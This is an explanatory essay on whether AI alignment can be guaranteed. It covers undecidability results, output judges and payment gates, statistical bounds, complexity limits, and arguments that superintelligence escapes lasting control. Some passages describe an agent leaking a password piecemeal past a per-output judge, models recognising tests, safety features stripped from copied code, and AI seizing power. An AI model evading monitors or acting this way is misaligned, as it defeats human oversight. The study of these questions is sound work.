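# Can AI alignment be guaranteed, and should alignment researchers be asked for guarantees?

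## What it would mean to guarantee that an AI system is aligned

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is aligned if it reliably does what the people responsible for it intend, and misaligned if it does not. AI alignment is the problem of making aligned systems. The problem already arises with the AI systems sold today, but most of the argument about guarantees concerns superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. People might be unable to correct or switch off a misaligned superintelligence, in which case they could not learn from the failure and try again.

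The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, did much to establish alignment as a field. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, he had come to see aligning such AI as a problem in its own right, and the institute shifted most of its research to alignment. MIRI says its leadership grew pessimistic in 2020 about finding a solution in time. It now calls for AI development to stop until someone solves the problem.

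A guarantee is a justified assurance that a stated property will hold. The assurance may be as strong as a mathematical proof or as weak as an informed judgement. The property may be as narrow as "makes no payment without approval" or as broad as "does what people intend". People disagree about whether alignment can be guaranteed partly because they have different assurances or properties in mind.

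### Four claims of impossibility

Someone who says that alignment is impossible, or that nobody can guarantee it, may mean any of the following:

- No aligned superintelligence can exist.
- One could exist, but people could not find out how to build it.
- People could build one, but could not tell that it was aligned.
- No single procedure can check every AI system and give the right verdict on whether it is aligned.

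If no aligned superintelligence can exist, research into building one is wasted effort. If one could exist but people aren't capable of building it, the outlook is just as bad for now, though better researchers or tools might change that. If people could build one but not recognise it, they might succeed by luck, at odds they couldn't estimate. The lack of a method that can check every system is a much milder limitation, because people might still be able to build one particular system and prove what they need to know about it.

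Only this last claim has been proved mathematically. It follows from Rice's theorem, the 1953 result that every non-trivial question about what programs compute is undecidable, which means that no single procedure answers it correctly for every program. The other three claims do not follow from this one.

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that the halting problem is undecidable, meaning that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it ever stops running. Roughly, anyone who had a perfect halting-checker could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Yet programmers often prove that particular programs halt. For example, a program might read a positive whole number, subtract one repeatedly, and stop at zero. The number falls at every step and cannot fall below zero, so the program stops whatever number it started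 from. This proof covers infinitely many inputs and is consistent with Turing's theorem.

The theorem shows that every proposed checker fails on some program. That program can differ from checker to checker, and there is no single program on which all checkers fail. For any one program, either a checker that always answers "halts" or one that always answers "runs for ever" is right, though both are useless as checkers. People may not know which of the two is right, and the theorem, which is about all programs, does not settle whether they can find out.

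Software engineers have made use of the gap. *Proving Program Termination*, by Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, relaxes the task slightly by allowing a tool to answer "unknown", as long as it never gives a wrong answer. Such a tool is sound, meaning that it never passes a bad program, but not complete, because it sometimes fails to pass a good one. Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko (2006) ran one such tool, Terminator, on 23 device drivers, the programs an operating system uses to control its hardware. The drivers had between 5,000 and 35,000 lines of code, and the aim was to prove that their routines always return control to the operating system. Runs took from five seconds to 44 hours and found eight termination bugs.

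The same reasoning carries over to alignment. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned, and put the weight on "arbitrary": developers could instead build systems out of parts and operations that they have already proved safe. Their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), closes with the remark that the lack of a general method does not make a provably aligned AI impossible. Rice's theorem even presupposes that some programs have the property in question, since a property that no program has would be trivial and the theorem would not apply. (A program that halts at once and does nothing would do, so this is no evidence that an aligned superintelligence exists.)

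Critics of alignment guarantees also accept that limited ones may be possible. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) disputes that Melo and colleagues have found a lasting solution, because a system that rewrites itself becomes a different system and needs a new proof, but allows that people can verify one fixed system at one moment. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, grants that narrow targets, such as limiting an agent to approved actions, may be achievable under restricted conditions. *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees* summarises both a paper giving lower bounds on how hard alignment is, even in favourable cases, and a paper giving formal guarantees for corrigibility, roughly a system's readiness to accept correction or shutdown.

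None of this makes it likely that people could prove things about a superintelligence. Programmers intend a device driver to halt and organise its code accordingly, and a proof can use that structure. A neural network gets its behaviour from training, and nobody wrote the reasons for that behaviour into it. It may well be true that nobody could ever verify a superintelligence, but showing this would take an argument about superintelligence specifically, because a theorem about all programs doesn't establish it.

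### Kinds of guarantee

Suppose a company handles its invoices with an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own by operating other software. The agent reads emails, matches invoices to orders and prepares payments, but it must never send money without approval. To check the agent, the company first needs a specification, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do. One possible specification is that every payment order reaching the bank must match an earlier approval by an authorised person for the same payee and amount, and that each approval can be used only once.

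The company could seek five kinds of assurance that the agent meets this requirement. The list below ranks them from strongest to weakest by how much each would establish if its assumptions held, without considering how likely those assumptions are.

The strongest guarantee would be a proof that covers every possible input. In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) makes a comparison with sorting algorithms. Computer scientists trust a sorting algorithm because they can prove that it puts any list in order, and a long run of correctly sorted lists would not give them the same confidence. Formal verification produces such proofs, which show mathematically that a program or model meets its specification. An AI agent has too many possible inputs to check one by one. A 1,000-character email, at eight bits per character, can take 2^8000 forms, a number with more than 2,400 digits.

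The company doesn't need to examine the agent's inner workings. Melo and colleagues describe a design in which a second program, the judge, inspects each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless one. For payments, the judge is a gate that passes an order to the bank only if a matching, unused approval is on file. If the gate's code is correct and orders have no other route to the bank, then no order goes out without an approval on file, whatever the agent does and however little anyone understands it. The agent must always finish its computation so that there is an output to judge, which a time limit can ensure. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that writing the judge is the hard part. It is a modest programming job for payments, but nobody has written a judge that checks whether an output does what people intend.

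The proof about the gate does not cover a thief who steals a manager's password and files a false approval. To reason about thieves, the company needs a world model, a mathematical description of the agent's surroundings from which one can derive the consequences of the agent's actions. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes combining a world model with a safety specification and a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification relative to the model. The result may be an upper bound on the probability of a violation. Suppose that in the company's world model, the yearly chance of a stolen password is at most 1 in 100,000, the yearly chance that the gate's hardware fails and lets everything through is at most 1 in 1,000,000, and an unapproved payment can occur in no other way. The chance of at least one of these events is at most the sum of the two, so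 the company has a bound of 11 in a million per year.

The arithmetic is correct, but the two input figures can be disputed, and so can the assumption that there is no other way. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to cover every future effect relevant to the specification and to err on the side of caution where feasible, though they do not ask for a complete description of the world. Großmann considers a sufficiently accurate world model a strong assumption in itself, especially in open, changing environments.

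A statistical bound from trials needs no world model. Suppose the company has no gate and relies on the agent's training. It runs the agent in a sealed-off copy of its systems on 10,000 invoices drawn at random from its real traffic and counts the unapproved payments. If there are none, it can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. (At a rate of p, the chance of 10,000 clean trials is (1 − p)^10,000, which drops below 5 per cent once p passes roughly 0.0003.) A rate just under that limit would still mean about 300 unapproved payments in a million invoices. The bound assumes that future invoices resemble the sample and that the agent behaves in use as it did in the trial. Test awareness, a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it, puts the second assumption in doubt.

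If the trials do turn up failures, a high score offers little reassurance. An agent that scores 99.9 per cent in 10,000 trials has made ten unapproved payments. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that such failures are more informative than the score, because they are what a safety claim has to rule out.

The safety case comes next. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The company might argue that an unapproved payment is unlikely because hired attackers spent a month trying to obtain one and failed, and that it would do limited harm because the bank caps daily transfers and can reverse them. The argument need not end in a number. A safety case ranks below a bound here because someone has to judge whether its parts support the conclusion, but it can include proofs and bounds as evidence, which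 would make it much stronger than this example.

The weakest assurance is a track record, for example that the agent has paid invoices for three years and has never sent money without approval. But fraudsters may not have tried anything in those years, or the supplier may have replaced the underlying model last week, in which case the record belongs to a different system. A first superintelligence would have no record until somebody switched it on.

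A higher place in the ranking does not necessarily mean greater practical worth. The proof about the gate would still hold if the agent tricked a manager into approving a fraudulent bill, because the specification requires only an authorised person's approval. Three years of audited accounts without fraud would be weaker evidence, but of something closer to what the company wanted.

### What would count as a solution

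Payment approval is one narrow property, and it is less obvious what solving alignment as a whole would require. Joe Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* gives a deliberately modest answer with four conditions. First, humanity has not lost control, which Carlsmith defines as AI systems seeking power that neither their designers nor their users intended them to have, and gaining so much of it that they dominate the world while humanity is powerless or extinct. Second, people have access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI, such as help in curing diseases, whether or not they choose to use it. Third, they have built superintelligent agents. Fourth, they can safely use those agents' main beneficial capabilities. Carlsmith calls the problem "avoided" if the world never builds such agents, and "handled" if it builds them and keeps control but cannot safely use their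 main abilities.

This definition leaves out much of what people expect from the word "solve". It does not require methods that would work on the most powerful AI physically possible, or that would let a developer keep pace with reckless competitors. It also does not require permanent safety, or an AI that shares the values people would hold after ideal reflection. Even safety for the next few decades is not required, since one developer could solve the problem in this sense while a rogue system elsewhere was about to take over. Carlsmith stops there because people would then have safe superintelligent help with the harder goals. If people could not find a safe way to go further even with that help, Carlsmith argues, they would not have done better on their own.

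The definition does not require a guarantee. In an earlier version, *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, Carlsmith wrote that strictly speaking no verification is necessary, since the system only has to be safe and useful in fact, and that people should not aim to "prove" or "guarantee" it. On this view, people could solve alignment by luck, and they might be unable to recognise an aligned superintelligence. The definition is coherent, but it gives little help to someone who must decide whether to switch a system on. Carlsmith does regard verification as important for other reasons.

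Others doubt that alignment is the kind of thing that can be solved. *why solving alignment is likely a category mistake*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares hoping for a solution to expecting a single paper to solve geopolitical stability. Großmann similarly objects to MIRI's call for a halt until there is a solution, arguing that alignment is a continuing task that changes with its environment. This argument counts against promises of permanent safety more than against Carlsmith's definition, which describes a state that people could reach on a particular date and later lose.

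Researchers who concede most of these difficulties often still maintain that alignment is "solvable in principle", but in online discussions they have meant quite different things by this. On the loosest reading, an aligned superintelligence involves no contradiction, so one exists in some logically possible world. Alignment could be solvable in this very weak sense even if nobody alive today could solve it, for instance because success depended on a nineteenth-century event that never happened. A stricter reading requires that an aligned program could run on a computer in the actual physical world, whether or not humans could ever find it. The strictest reading requires a path from the present state of the world to such a machine, which is what matters to anyone funding the research. The usual supporting arguments, such as that humans manage to align with other humans or that other engineering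 problems once looked impossible, are loose analogies that do little to show such a path exists.

The meaning of "alignment" shifts in these exchanges as much as that of "in principle" does. One proposed minimum is control over an AI's components that keeps it from causing human extinction, with a probability above some high floor that people can guarantee. This makes a guarantee part of the definition of alignment. If a superintelligence happened to be safe and useful but nobody could put a bound on the risk, it could satisfy Carlsmith's definition of a solution but would fail this one.

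## The argument that alignment cannot be verified in general

A checker that could correctly determine whether any given AI system is aligned could also solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist. Some authors draw the much stronger conclusion that nobody could verify a superintelligence. Others have added results about the computing resources that checking requires, which apply even to ordinary computers with limited memory. How widely these results apply depends on details of the proofs, most of which are short.

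### From the halting problem to a safety checker

Suppose someone offers a perfect safety checker. It takes the code of any program and the input that the program will receive, always finishes, and answers correctly whether running the program on that input would harm people. Its owner could then find out whether any program T stops on any input I:

1. Write a new program with two steps. It first runs T on I, sealed off from the outside world so that this step cannot hurt anyone. It then does something harmful, such as opening the floodgates of a dam.
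2. The new program reaches the floodgates only if T stops. If T runs for ever, the gates stay shut.
3. Give the new program to the safety checker without running it. If the checker answers "harmful", T stops on I. If it answers "harmless", T never stops.

Turing proved that no program can settle this for every T and I, so there is no perfect safety checker.

Rice's theorem extends this argument from floodgates to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. The proof assumes that a program that loops forever lacks the property. (If it has the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead.) Some other program, G, has the property. We can write a new program that first runs T on I and, if T stops, treats its own input exactly as G would. If T stops, the new program behaves like G and has the property. If T doesn't stop, the new program runs forever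 and lacks it. A checker for the property could therefore be used to find out whether T stops. The theorem applies to alignment as long as being aligned depends only on what a system does with each input.

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply the floodgate argument to superintelligence. They grant that people could state a reliable control strategy exactly, in a programming language. Containment then needs one program to predict whether the AI will do harm in the present state of the world, and another to block the AI if so. The predictor is the perfect safety checker, which cannot exist for all programs. To apply this result to a superintelligence, they assume that it can simulate any program, that its input can contain any program, and that its operations include at least one harmful action.

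With these assumptions, the argument can apply even to a single fixed AI. If the AI runs whatever program it finds in its input, predicting what it does on every input is as hard as predicting what every program does. The argument is therefore harder to dismiss than it first looks.

Still, the ability to simulate any program makes harm unpredictable only if the simulated programs can also take the harmful action. The proof about the payment gate, for instance, holds whatever code the invoice agent runs. A superintelligence might have so many ways to cause harm that nobody could put a gate on all of them. That would be a serious reason for pessimism, but it does not come from computability theory.

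Engineers can check train-scheduling software by restricting themselves to a manageable class of programs. Alfonseca and colleagues think this wouldn't work for a superintelligence, because its programmers would use a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation) and its input would be the state of the world. The language can't be the obstacle, since C is Turing-complete and the tool Terminator has been used to prove that routines in C device drivers halt. The open-ended input is a better objection. They also conclude that a checker will have, at best, "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". This applies to a checker that must return yes or no every time, but not to one that, like Terminator, can return "unknown".

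The paper illustrates how hard prediction can be with the busy beaver, a tiny program that prints as many symbols as possible before it stops. The five-state record holder, which Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock discovered in 1989, stops after 47,176,870 steps. When the paper appeared, about 40 programs of similar size were suspected of running forever, but nobody had proved that they do. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof that the 1989 program is the champion. For six states, the paper gives a record of more than 10^36,534 steps. People can sometimes work out whether a program stops even when the problem looked hopeless, but the difficulty grows extremely fast with the program's size.

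Alfonseca and colleagues also observe that nobody has proved that opening a phone app won't lead to nuclear war, yet people use their phones anyway. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They may be right, but undecidability can't be the reason, because it applies to phones too.

### Particular programs and arbitrary programs

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at the University of Cambridge, accepts the proof but does not accept the conclusion many press reports drew from it. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) relies on the distinction, familiar from the halting problem, between checking every program and checking a particular one. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

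CSER responds to the assumption about simulation by arguing that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. The problems people want solved are not arbitrary, so a useful system would run routines that are likely to finish and to help solve them. Similarly, a person could carry out any program with pencil and paper, but people have reasons for choosing which calculations to do.

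The distinction between particular and arbitrary programs is enough to refute the impossibility claim. The point about subroutines is weaker, because AI agents now routinely write and run their own programs, and much of their usefulness comes from doing so. Developers can limit how long these programs run, which removes the halting problem but may still leave a great deal to check. CSER concedes that complex programs can have unintended consequences that nobody predicts in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

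Fox (2024) raises a different objection in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. Rice's theorem covers only properties that depend on which output a program gives for each input. Fox separates these from traits of the program itself, such as its number of states. Some programs have five states and others don't, but a checker can tell which by counting the states.

Rice's theorem does not apply to containment as Fox defines it, because programs that compute the same thing can differ in whether they are contained. A contained machine must keep dangerous information out of its outputs and must also avoid exposing it while running. Fox describes a machine that writes a secret into its memory, erases it, and then does exactly what some contained machine does. The two machines give the same outputs, but the first is not contained, because an observer could have read the secret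 in its memory.

This is correct, but it doesn't rule out other proofs that containment is undecidable. Fox leaves the question open and still suspects that it is. The floodgate argument supports the suspicion. Suppose a program runs T on I in a coded form that exposes nothing, and then prints the secret. Fox's definition requires that neither a program's working nor its output expose the secret, so this program is contained only if T never stops. A perfect containment checker would therefore again solve the halting problem. Fox's discussion of containment does not address this argument.

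Fox's more useful lesson is that anyone who wants a verdict on every machine has to ask how machines work, not only what they do. For example, a checker can read a program's code to confirm that it contains no instruction that opens a network connection. If such instructions are the only way to send data out, no program that passes the check can send secrets. The check also rejects many harmless programs, including any with a network instruction that never runs.

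### Systems that always halt

Melo and colleagues propose a restriction that starts with systems that always halt, such as an ordinary neural network, which performs a fixed number of simple operations. Whether such a network satisfies the judge function is decidable, because if its inputs are L bits long, a checker could in principle run it on all 2^L of them and apply the judge function to each output. But this would take far too long. With inputs of only 100 bits, a computer that tried a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years.

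Loops complicate this because a language model produces text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, and nothing ensures that it ever will. Developers therefore cap the number of steps. An agent calls the model repeatedly, and this outer loop needs its own cap. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a set number of rounds. They want few enough final states, about 32, for human specialists to examine each one.

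If a system is guaranteed to halt, we can determine whether it is aligned, but we may find that it isn't. Melo and colleagues point out that developers could use the same construction to build a provably misaligned system. Filtering every output through the judge avoids the 2^L checks, but safety then depends entirely on the judge, which is hard to write.

One difficulty is that the output may itself be a program. The judge must then decide whether running it would do harm, which the floodgate argument shows is undecidable. The judge can reject every program it fails to clear, which makes it a sound but incomplete checker, but someone still has to find such a checker that lets enough useful programs through.

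A series of outputs can also be harmful even when each one looks innocent. For example, an agent could leak a ten-character password by putting one character in each of ten emails. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a judge defined for single outputs gives no assurance about an agent running in a loop. A judge that evaluates the whole history could do better, but its specification would have to cover every combination of outputs.

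The design also needs a harmless output to substitute whenever the judge blocks one. Holding back a payment for a day is usually harmless, but an autopilot cannot safely do nothing during a landing. The judge also needs a world model, because whether an output does what people intend usually depends on its consequences, and the proof is only as reliable as that model. Writing a judge for alignment as a whole would require solving most of the original problem.

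### The cost of checking finite systems

The halting problem is decidable in principle for real computers, because their memory is finite. A machine with m bits of memory has 2^m possible states, so if it receives no further input, within 2^m steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state and loop forever. But a single megabit of memory allows 2^1,000,000 states, so the obstacle for real machines is the amount of computation required.

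Computer scientists count a method as fast, or tractable, if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that have a fast method. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. The hardest questions in NP are called NP-complete, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every question in NP. Most researchers believe P differs from NP, which would mean no NP-complete question has a fast method, but nobody has proved it.

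Agarwal argues that no verifier of alignment can be sound, complete and tractable at once. For ordinary neural networks, the argument relies on a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues about networks whose units pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network behaves simply once it is known which units are passing numbers on, but there can be an enormous number of such patterns. Katz and colleagues showed that deciding whether such a network can violate even a simple linear specification is NP-complete. If P differs from NP, every sound and complete verifier is therefore slow on some networks. For systems that can carry out any computation, Rice's theorem gives the stronger result that no sound and complete verifier exists.

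Agarwal also trained a small network, with two inputs and 32 internal units, to give outputs of at least 0.5 throughout a square region. A fast and sound tool certified this for up to 49 per cent of the region and gave no verdict from 64 per cent upwards. For the whole region, the tool could show only that outputs stay above 0.0002. The network gave the right answers on 95 per cent of a grid of test points, so its output may fall below 0.5 somewhere, in which case the tool was right not to certify it. An exact check would be easy for a network this small. Its 32 units divide the plane of inputs into at most 529 pieces, and on each piece the output is a linear function whose minimum lies at a corner. With 32 or more inputs, the same number of units could produce more than four billion pieces, so an exact check could take far more computation.

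NP-completeness concerns the worst case. According to MIT lecture notes, programs often solve satisfiability, the best-known NP-complete problem, very efficiently, although some instances still take exponential time. Agarwal likewise describes exact verification as practical for moderate-sized components such as embedded controllers. Large language models are far bigger, and we cannot tell from the theorem whether a particular one would be easy or hard to verify.

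A separate theorem in the same paper is meant to hold even if P equals NP. Agarwal explains it with a toy system that receives a number between 0 and 1 and answers 1 if the number is above a threshold, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if it answers 1 on at least 95 per cent of inputs, so its threshold must be at most 0.05. A system with a threshold of 0.04 answers 1 on 96 per cent of inputs and passes, while a threshold of 0.06 gives 94 per cent and fails.

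Suppose a verifier tries the nine inputs 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. Both systems answer 1 every time, so the verifier must give them the same verdict. If it passes both, it is unsound, and if it rejects both, it is incomplete. A sound verifier must therefore reject both, along with every other aligned system, because all thresholds from 0 to 0.05 produce the same nine answers. More generally, n trials leave a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide. If the cut-off lies in the middle of that gap, a sound verifier wrongly rejects aligned systems over a range of at least 1/(2(n + 1)), which is 0.05 for nine trials and 0.005 for 99.

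The example depends on a poor choice of inputs. One trial at exactly 0.05 separates the two systems and gives the right verdict for every threshold except 0.05. Agarwal avoids this problem in the general bound by choosing the cut-off after the verifier has chosen its inputs, but a real verifier would know the cut-off in advance.

A more basic problem is that the theorem as stated is false in its own example. Agarwal defines a verifier as a procedure that receives the system itself, and here the system is just its threshold. A verifier can read the number 0.04, compare it with 0.05, and pass the system, which makes it sound, complete and fast. The proof wrongly treats the answers to trial inputs as the only evidence the verifier has.

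If the theorem held for verifiers that read the network, it would prove that P differs from NP. If P equaled NP, the network question that Katz and colleagues studied would have a sound, complete and fast checker, which the theorem rules out. Agarwal considers this case, supposes that such a checker exists, and concludes that it must be incomplete, which contradicts the supposition.

The theorem does hold for auditors who can only send inputs to a system and look at the answers, as outsiders often must. The report later discusses how much they can learn that way. Gumbau Mezquita makes a similar mistake in claiming that any verifier that finishes must inspect only a bounded fragment of a system's behaviour. The short proof that the countdown program halts on every whole number is a counterexample. For verifiers that can read a system, the real obstacle is how much work it takes to determine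 from a large network's weights what the network does.

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) gives a simpler proof that checking whether a policy is safe is computationally hard. For any logical formula with m true-or-false variables, one can build a policy that reads m bits, acts safely if they make the formula true, and acts unsafely otherwise. The policy is safe on every input exactly when the formula is a tautology, meaning that it is always true. For example, "A or not A" gives a safe policy, while "A or B" gives one that acts unsafely on one input in four. Recognising tautologies is coNP-complete, which means that it is among the hardest problems in coNP, the class of problems where a "no" answer has a short proof. If P differs from NP, no fast method can recognise all tautologies, so none can check all such policies.

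Yao extends the result to checkers that tolerate a failure rate below 2^−m, where m is the number of variables, and claims that for complex systems this covers the one-in-a-billion standard that society would demand. But the proof does not cover that standard for systems with 30 or more variables, because 2^−30 is slightly less than one in a billion and the threshold falls further with each added variable. With 29 variables or fewer, a computer can try all the inputs, of which there are at most 537 million. For larger systems, about three billion random trials without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion, provided that the trials resemble real use.

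Another of Yao's theorems is that safe networks have zero volume in the space of possible networks, so training would never find one. The proof assumes that an arbitrarily small change to a safe network's weights can make it unsafe. This is true only of networks at the edge of safety, because a network with some margin stays safe if the change is small enough. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random linear policies (0.372 per cent) met the safety threshold, so safe policies were rare but not impossible to find.

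### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita objects to the proposal to build only systems that halt, on the grounds that checking one finite system does not amount to checking every finite configuration it might run on. A theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 makes the general question undecidable. But developers seldom need an answer for hardware of every possible size. There are finitely many configurations below any fixed size, so the question is decidable for them, though answering it may take a great deal of computation. A particular design may also have a proof that works at every size, as the payment gate does.

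Gumbau Mezquita's more distinctive claim concerns systems that rewrite themselves, modelled as a rule that takes the current program and returns the next version. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status after an update. Some programs have this property and others lack it, so no algorithm can tell in every case whether a program has it. Gumbau Mezquita infers that even when the current version is known to be safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be, and that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate.

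The inference fails in the paper's own example, where "safe" means "answers every input". The update keeps the program's answer to the input 0 and makes it run forever on every other input. No updated program answers every input, so anyone who knows the current version is safe also knows the next one isn't. The undecidable question is whether the current version was safe.

A different example, a system that harmlessly prints the text of a program today and becomes that program tomorrow, would support part of the claim. Today's version is safe, and no general method can tell, for every such system, whether tomorrow's version will be. But this is again a result about arbitrary updates, and developers can restrict which updates they allow. A chess program could add openings to its repertoire every night while the part that lists legal moves stays the same. Its makers could still prove, for all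 future versions, that it will only play legal moves.

Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality, and for broad properties that may well be true. Nobody has identified a part of a superintelligence that developers could hold fixed to keep the rest aligned however it changes. Having one AI supervise another runs into the same difficulty. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor able to follow everything a general AI does must be just as general, and so needs a supervisor of its own. The payment gate avoids this regress because it only has to follow payment orders, but no supervisor that simple is known for alignment as a whole.

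### What depends on unproved assumptions

The halting argument and the results that use Rice's or Trakhtenbrot's theorem need no unproved assumption. Agarwal's result for ordinary networks and Yao's result about tautologies assume that P differs from NP. Gumbau Mezquita adds that checking even one fixed environment can be intractable for some specifications in a rich logical language. This result needs only the weaker assumption that P differs from PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

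None of these assumptions implies that checking takes exponential time. A method might need n^(log n) steps on inputs of length n, a number that eventually outgrows every fixed power of n but is far less than 2^n. At n = 1,000, with logarithms to base 2, this is about 2^99 steps, compared with 2^1,000.

Researchers have often relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis to get exponential bounds. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether variables can be set to true or false so that they satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Williams, in *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, asks whether 3-SAT with n variables can be solved in 2^(εn) time for every ε above zero. The hypothesis is that for some ε above zero, no algorithm can solve it that fast.

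In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the exponential time hypothesis false. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) covered the result in a blog post, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, and Aaronson (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(n/√log n), where n is the number of variables. This eventually beats 2^(εn) for every positive ε, but the improvement grows very slowly with n. At a million variables, the square root of the natural logarithm is about 3.7, so, leaving constants aside, the exponent falls from 1,000,000 to about 270,000. Reducing the exponent by a factor of a thousand would take e^1,000,000 variables. The algorithm does not run in polynomial time, and whether P equals NP remains open, so the theorems that assume only P ≠ NP or P ≠ PSPACE are unaffected.

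The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis matters for the broader claim in Yao's summary, also shown in a diagram in the paper, that proving safety becomes "exponentially harder" as AI gets smarter. coNP-completeness alone doesn't support that claim. The hypothesis, which Yao never mentions, would have supported it, because Yao's construction turns a formula with m variables into a policy with m input bits, so an exponential bound for formulas would have carried over to policies. An exponential bound might still hold, since Yao allows formulas of any shape, but it would need a different assumption. Gumbau Mezquita overreaches in the same way by inferring from P ≠ PSPACE that some specifications have no sub-exponential checking procedure.

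Yao separately argues for an exponential bound by assuming that pseudorandom functions are secure, meaning that their outputs look random to anyone without the secret key. The refutation does not by itself break these functions, because rewriting one as a 3-SAT problem can add enough variables to cancel the new algorithm's speedup. In Yao's construction, a policy causes a catastrophe whenever the first bit of such a function's output is 1, and Yao argues that detecting this takes exponential effort. But that bit is 1 for about half of all inputs, so a tester who tried 20 random inputs in a sealed-off copy would miss the danger only about once in a million attempts.

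## The argument that a superintelligent system cannot be kept under lasting control

Several authors argue, for quite different reasons, that control over a superintelligence must eventually fail, however well its builders do their work. On this view, even if people built an aligned superintelligence by luck, without being able to verify it, their luck could not last.

### Control and safety

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, asks how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. The paper distinguishes four kinds of control, using a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!":

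- Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway.
- Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe place, such as the hard shoulder.
- Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop.
- Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order. It stops at a gym because its model of the passenger predicts that exercise would help.

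The passenger decides less with each step down the list. Yampolskiy argues that no point on it is satisfactory:

1. Either people or the AI must have the final say.
2. People who have the final say can give contradictory or malicious orders, so the AI may do harm.
3. If the AI has the final say, people are not in control.
4. Therefore no arrangement provides both control and safety.

Step 2 shows only that people in control could cause harm, so the conclusion depends on counting any possibility of harm as a failure of safety. By that standard, nobody has ever safely controlled a car, since any driver could steer into a wall. Yampolskiy accepts the strict standard and says there is no partial safety where human existence is at stake. But a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction and a one-in-two risk both fall short of perfect safety, and the argument gives no way to tell which is closer to the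 truth.

Step 1 leaves out shared control. People could command a superintelligence in everything except a few catastrophic matters, where it would refuse. They would then lack control over those matters, but by their own choice, and it seems too demanding to count this as losing control. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) uses a looser definition, on which one system controls another if it can influence it to bring about the states it wants. People who want a world without engineered plagues keep control in this sense when their AI refuses to help make one. (People also want conflicting things, which is a separate difficulty.)

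Yampolskiy concentrates on the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution for that case would also work for easier ones. But even if nobody can control such a system, people may still be able to control less capable ones. Yampolskiy agrees that a fixed program for playing noughts and crosses is fully controllable.

The paper also quotes an argument that proving one AI system safe wouldn't keep every system under control. Even if somebody proved that an advanced AI was safe, someone else could copy its code, remove the safety features and distribute the result with no way to recall it, or could write an unsafe AI independently. This is right, but it relies on nobody being able to stop the second person, and a safe superintelligence that came first might be able to.

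Yampolskiy found no rigorous argument that lasting control is possible, either. Yudkowsky, whom the paper quotes at length, objects that a claim of theoretical impossibility covers every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it. When he calls the problem "impossible", he means only that no solution is in sight. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects that clean algorithmic problems usually either can be solved within ten years or turn out to be provably impossible, so he takes early failure as weak evidence of difficulty.

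### Selection among self-maintaining machines

Remmelt Ellen and Forrest Landry, Ellen's mentor, argue that even a superintelligence that started out aligned would end up killing everyone, without anybody having intended it. They have in mind machinery that learns, and that also runs, repairs and reproduces itself without human help. *Limits to Control*, a collection of writing on this line of thought, calls it "fully autonomous AI". The argument runs roughly as follows:

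1. Such machinery changes as it learns and replaces its parts.
2. Variants whose side effects happen to help them last and spread will become more common, whatever their designers wanted.
3. The conditions that favour machines lie largely outside the range that people can survive. Computer chips, for example, need no oxygen and tolerate a much wider range of pressures.
4. Built-in controls cannot detect and correct all of these side effects.
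5. Therefore the machinery will in time make the planet uninhabitable for people.

Landry estimates that this would take less than 500 years. The argument above is meant to show that extinction becomes certain given enough time. Ellen distinguishes this conclusion from the weaker claim that nobody could ever establish a sound statistical limit on the risk of extinction. Ellen thinks even the weaker claim would be a reason not to build such machinery.

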